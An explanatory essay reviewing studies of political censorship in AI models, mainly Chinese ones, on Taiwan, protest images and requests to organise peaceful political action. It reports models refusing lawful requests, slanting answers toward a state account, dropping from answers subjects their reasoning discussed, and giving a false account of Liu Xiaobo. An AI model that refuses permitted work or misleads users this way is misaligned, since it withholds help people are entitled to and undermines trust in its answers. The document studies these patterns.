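DeepSeek's R1 model writes out its reasoning before answering, so researchers can compare the two. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that China had censored. They received no answer on twelve topics. DeepSeek's service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of these and a blank response for the other eight.

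On another 72 topics, about 11% of the total, the reasoning discussed the subject but the answer contained none of its key words. Many of these answers concerned criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action. The researchers found no such cases among 20 uncontroversial topics. That result is weak evidence by itself, because a set of 20 topics would contain no cases about one time in ten even if the true rate were also 11%. However, answers on sensitive topics also shared fewer key words with the reasoning in general.

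Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's own. R1 was less likely to use words such as "data", "oversight" and "media", and more likely to use "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Some of these differences may only reflect the two models' ordinary styles. The comparison also would not reveal any restriction that the two DeepSeek models share.

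The 72 off-topic answers are more useful evidence about the cause. R1 had already written about the subject, so ignorance cannot explain why the answers left it out. Either R1 had learned to drop the subject, or a separate program replaced the answers before users saw them.

Censorship can also affect a model's reasoning. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, found that R1's reasoning about Taiwan included a reminder to convey the "One China" principle, under which Taiwan belongs to China. Comparing the reasoning with the answer would not reveal this censorship, because both follow the official line.

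### Taiwan in two languages

Ko asked 17 models, in Chinese and English, ten questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country and who governs it. To pass, an answer had to avoid a list of the Chinese government's phrases and acknowledge the sovereignty of Taiwan's government. An answer that neutrally set out both sides' claims might fail, so the scores measure agreement with Taiwan's position as well as accuracy. Ko did most of the scoring alone.

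| Model | Passes in Chinese | Passes in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

Ko argues that DeepSeek Chat's lower score in English suggests deliberate tuning to spread Chinese propaganda abroad, because training on censored Chinese text should lower scores more in Chinese. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek Chat's results differed between the two languages on only four questions, and if language made no difference, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Two other Chinese models did worse in English by one question, and a third did better by one. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, the standard script in Taiwan, which may have led the models to give answers closer to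 those in Taiwanese text.

### From refusal to reframing

Counts of refusals or missing key words will usually overlook answers that discuss a sensitive subject at length but still mislead. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in nine open models that can read images. They collected 21,708 responses to 200 images, including photographs of protests, dissidents and detention camps. They classed a response as "state-aligned" if it advanced the Chinese government's account against the documented facts. One model, for example, described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed national pride.

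| Origin of models | State-aligned when asked in Chinese | State-aligned when asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Two other models | 6.4% | 1.6% |

All nine models gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese, and asking in Chinese multiplied the odds of such an answer by about 3.7. The difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models is less certain. Chinese models gave state-aligned answers at about 3.2 times the rate of the others when one model judged the answers, but 1.6 times when another did, and the study included two non-Chinese models.

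When the researchers named the subject in the question, 36.5% of answers were state-aligned, compared with 9.8% when they showed a picture and asked for a description. The models seem to slant their answers only when they recognise the subject. Even a silhouette of students on hunger strike in 1989 drew state-aligned answers in 9 of 54 attempts, while silhouettes of a cat and a child drew none.

Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

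| Model | Refusals | State-aligned answers | Typical length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Judged by refusals alone, Qwen would seem to have become more open. But users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, and a fluent answer gives them no such warning. China's limit on refusing permitted questions gives companies a reason to make this change, though the study cannot show that Alibaba acted for that reason.

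The models also differ in size and design, and longer answers have more room for a slanted phrase. Length cannot be the only cause, because answers became slightly shorter between the last two generations while the state-aligned share rose by more than half. The true rates may be higher than those in the table, because both judging models missed more than half of the answers that most of the human experts considered state-aligned, although the experts often disagreed with one another.

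### Changing only the country, the crowd or the cause

Liu and colleagues asked four American and four Chinese models for help with such things as rigging an election, censoring the press or staging a coup. The Chinese models refused 89% of these requests and the American models 65%. Refusal rates like these are hard to interpret, because most people would want a model to refuse such requests, so the higher rate here looks like better behaviour.

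The gap between the Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for these political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But randomly labelling the eight models as Chinese or American would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

Their main experiment used requests that are harmless in most democracies. The user is an ordinary citizen who wants help with something lawful and peaceful concerning one of 18 policies, such as a minimum wage or a tax reform. Liu and colleagues varied three things:

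- **Country.** The request concerned cities in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place.
- **Potential for collective action.** The user wanted either to organise other people, for instance in a petition, boycott or strike, or to write something alone.
- **Political direction.** The user either supported or opposed the government's policy.

Pairing every combination with every policy gave 216 requests. In each set, only the names of the cities and the government changed between countries, so a model that treated the versions differently must have been responding to those names.

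| Setting | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 62 percentage points when a request was set in China instead of a foreign country. Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. The audit also used invented places to check whether naming any location would have the same effect, and the models treated them much like foreign cities.

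The table below shows how the Chinese models responded to the other two changes, averaged over all three settings.

| The user's position | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposes the policy | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The refusal rate rose by 27 points on average when a request involved organising others, and by 15 when it opposed the government. People who wanted to organise peacefully in support of a policy were still refused 53.7% of the time. This is the most informative figure, because a model that had learned only to protect the government from criticism should have helped them.

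General caution does not explain the pattern well either. If the models were avoiding crowds, they should also refuse more often when asked to help organise a charity book drive, but organising others raised the refusal rate for such non-political events by only 8 points. If they were avoiding politics in general, refusal rates should be about the same whichever country the request concerned. The results better fit a narrower rule under which organised political activity is sensitive, especially in China, even when it helps the government.

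Such a rule would make sense for an authoritarian state. People are more willing to protest when they expect others to join them, and a rally in favour of a policy shows them how many people will turn out. Its organisers could also use the same contacts later for a different cause. The rule would also match how censors have treated posts on Chinese social media.

The evidence for this rule is stronger for some models than for others.

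| Chinese model | Increase when the request concerns China | Increase when it involves organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 38 points | 49 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 58 points | 42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 74 points | 19 points |
| DeepSeek | 79 points | −2 points |

All four models refused much more often when the request concerned China, but DeepSeek did not distinguish between organising and writing alone. It refused 90% of requests about China, so its refusal rate could not rise much further. Doubao refused 61% of requests about foreign democracies, so general caution probably explains more of its behaviour. All four companies operate under the same national rules, so the differences between their models must come largely from each company's own data and decisions.

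The comparison with non-political events is also fairly weak. Liu and colleagues used only 12 requests about these events, and the difference between 27 and 8 points is no longer statistically significant once the test accounts for there being only four models.

The models may also have refused because the requests could put the user at risk. Holding a demonstration in Beijing without official approval is risky whatever cause it supports, and a model might not accept the user's assurance that it would be lawful. This would explain some refusals to help government supporters organise. It is a poor explanation for refusing to help someone write a critical newspaper essay, although that can also be risky in China.

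When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising others was about the same, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to under 20, partly because the models refused less openly. More than a fifth of the answers in Chinese gave heavily qualified or partial help, compared with about 2% in English. Counting these as failures to help widens the gap to 32 points. An audit that looks only for refusals will miss some of the restriction, as with the Qwen image models.

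Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models often complied when someone reworded a refused request, so a restriction that causes frequent refusals can still be easy to get around.

### American models and Grok

American models also refused some requests about China but almost none about other countries. Nearly all the requests they refused about China involved organising other people. Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that they refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against a Chinese policy and nearly a quarter of requests to organise in support of one.

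No law required this behaviour. American developers may have trained their models to avoid putting users in danger, in which case protests against the Chinese government would obviously raise concern. The models may also have learned the behaviour from text about China. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that unequal treatment of China does not by itself prove that Chinese regulation is the cause.

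Two less detailed reports have similar findings. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate…*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refuse to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise the leaders of democracies. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is better treated as a lead than as evidence.

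Grok 3 passed five of Ko's ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and six in English, the lowest scores of the American models tested. Its owner, Elon Musk, has publicly promised to change some of its political answers, but Ko's questions do not cover the subjects he complained about, such as left-wing violence. The low scores are therefore not evidence that his views shaped the model. A better test would put questions on those subjects to versions of Grok from before and after his promises, with the same system prompt, and to other companies' models over the same period. If only Grok's answers moved towards his views, training would be a plausible cause.

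On domestic politics, Ko cites work by Peng and others, who found that most of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East leaned left or centre-left. This lean could come from the training text, the people who rate the models' answers or a developer's intentions, and a score on a political test cannot show which.

### Censored text, trained rules and filters

Buyl and others, who collected most of the answers that Noels and colleagues used, found that models from different regions took different ideological positions. State pressure, local culture, company policy or any mixture of them could explain the differences.

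Political influence can enter through training text without any decision by the model's owner. Liu and colleagues cite research that found material from state-controlled media in training datasets. Exposure to this material led models to give more favourable descriptions of the leaders and institutions those media promote. The state may have written it only for human readers.

The effect of language on non-Chinese models supports this explanation. In Yang and colleagues' study, the state-aligned share of these models' answers rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese, and their developers had no obvious reason to want that. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that Western models tended to censor answers in simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in traditional characters. A company that deliberately banned a topic would be unlikely to exempt one script, but text from the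 mainland and text from Taiwan often describe the same events differently.

Ko suggests a more ordinary source of slanted text. An international standard for place codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and airlines, hotels and online shops copy the label onto their websites. A model could learn it from thousands of pages written without a political purpose. Ko did not measure how often the label appears in training data, so the explanation is a guess.

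Training text alone cannot explain the behaviour of the Chinese models. They refused far more often than American models even in English. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, naming China had a larger effect in English than in Chinese, but we would expect the opposite if Chinese text were the main cause. On 72 topics, R1 wrote about a subject in its reasoning but avoided it in its answer. These findings suggest that someone trained the models to withhold content or added a program that withholds it.

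There is some direct evidence that the regulator caused such changes. Pan and Xu quote the Cyberspace Administration of China on a campaign it ran between April and July 2025. The regulator said that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies, including 360, made their systems better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator was describing its own success, and its examples concern data and filters, not rewards. The campaign also cannot explain BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate, which Pan and Xu measured two years earlier.

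Audits can sometimes show whether a restriction is in the model's parameters or in a separate filter. Ko found signs of both when testing Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. For some questions the service returned an error, which suggests a filter blocked them. For others the model itself replied that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

Open models give clearer evidence, because researchers can run them without the company's filters. Yang and colleagues tested only open models, so the state-aligned answers they recorded probably came from the models' parameters. Naseh and others found in *R1dacted* (2025) that R1's restrictions carry over to models trained on its output. Qiu and colleagues reported that these smaller models showed much more censorship than the full R1 did through DeepSeek's own service. The smaller models began as versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so some of their restrictions may have come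 from Alibaba.

It matters whether a restriction is in a filter or in the model's parameters, because a filter affects only people who use that company's service, while a restriction in the parameters remains when someone copies the model. But a restriction in the parameters may not come from a reward. If a developer publishes a version of its model from each training stage, researchers could ask every version the same questions to see when the refusals begin.

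### When a refusal is a fault

If a Chinese model refuses to help organise a rally in Beijing, its training target may be exactly what the regulator wants. The target would then be correctly specified for the regulator but wrong for a citizen who wants to hold a lawful, peaceful rally, because it serves a goal the citizen does not share. Better training techniques would not help this citizen and could make the refusal harder to get around.

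Refusing to help with a critical essay is harder to classify. The state may want less censorship than this, but a cautious company could decide that the written ban on harming the nation's image covers the essay. Whether the model refuses too much therefore depends on whether the standard is the text of the rules or how officials apply them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the four Chinese models could distinguish mobilising from non-mobilising requests by asking them only to classify each request by its potential for collective action. Doubao refused to classify most requests to organise people in China. The other three correctly classified critical writing by one person as non-mobilising 95% of the time. But when asked to fulfil the requests, they refused about a fifth of those they had classified as non-mobilising.

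The models could already make this distinction, which suggests that the extra refusals do not have a technical cause. Their developers probably had little reason to use that ability, since a needless refusal does them less harm than an answer that offends the authorities. The comparison is imperfect, because the models classified the requests in Chinese but had refused them in English. A model that can label a request correctly may also need training before it acts on the label.

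Some failures are faults by almost any standard. Doubao refuses so many lawful political requests about foreign democracies that it is hard to see which Chinese interest this serves. The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist misinforms users and also conflicts with China's rules, which require developers to make answers more accurate. That answer may have been an ordinary error caused by too little training data about him. The training objective could also have penalised the true answer without teaching the model to say that it would not discuss the subject.

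The American refusals may be faults by the companies' own standards. A developer that trained its model to keep users safe probably did not intend to make it less useful to critics of the Chinese government than to supporters. If so, the training target was a faulty proxy for safety, and the developer could correct it without changing its goals.

A restriction that reflects one owner's obligations can become an unwanted side effect when the model moves to a new owner. For example, a company in Brazil that builds a product on an open Chinese model may inherit that model's refusals, although no Brazilian law requires them and the company never chose them. The company may not discover them unless it tests for them.
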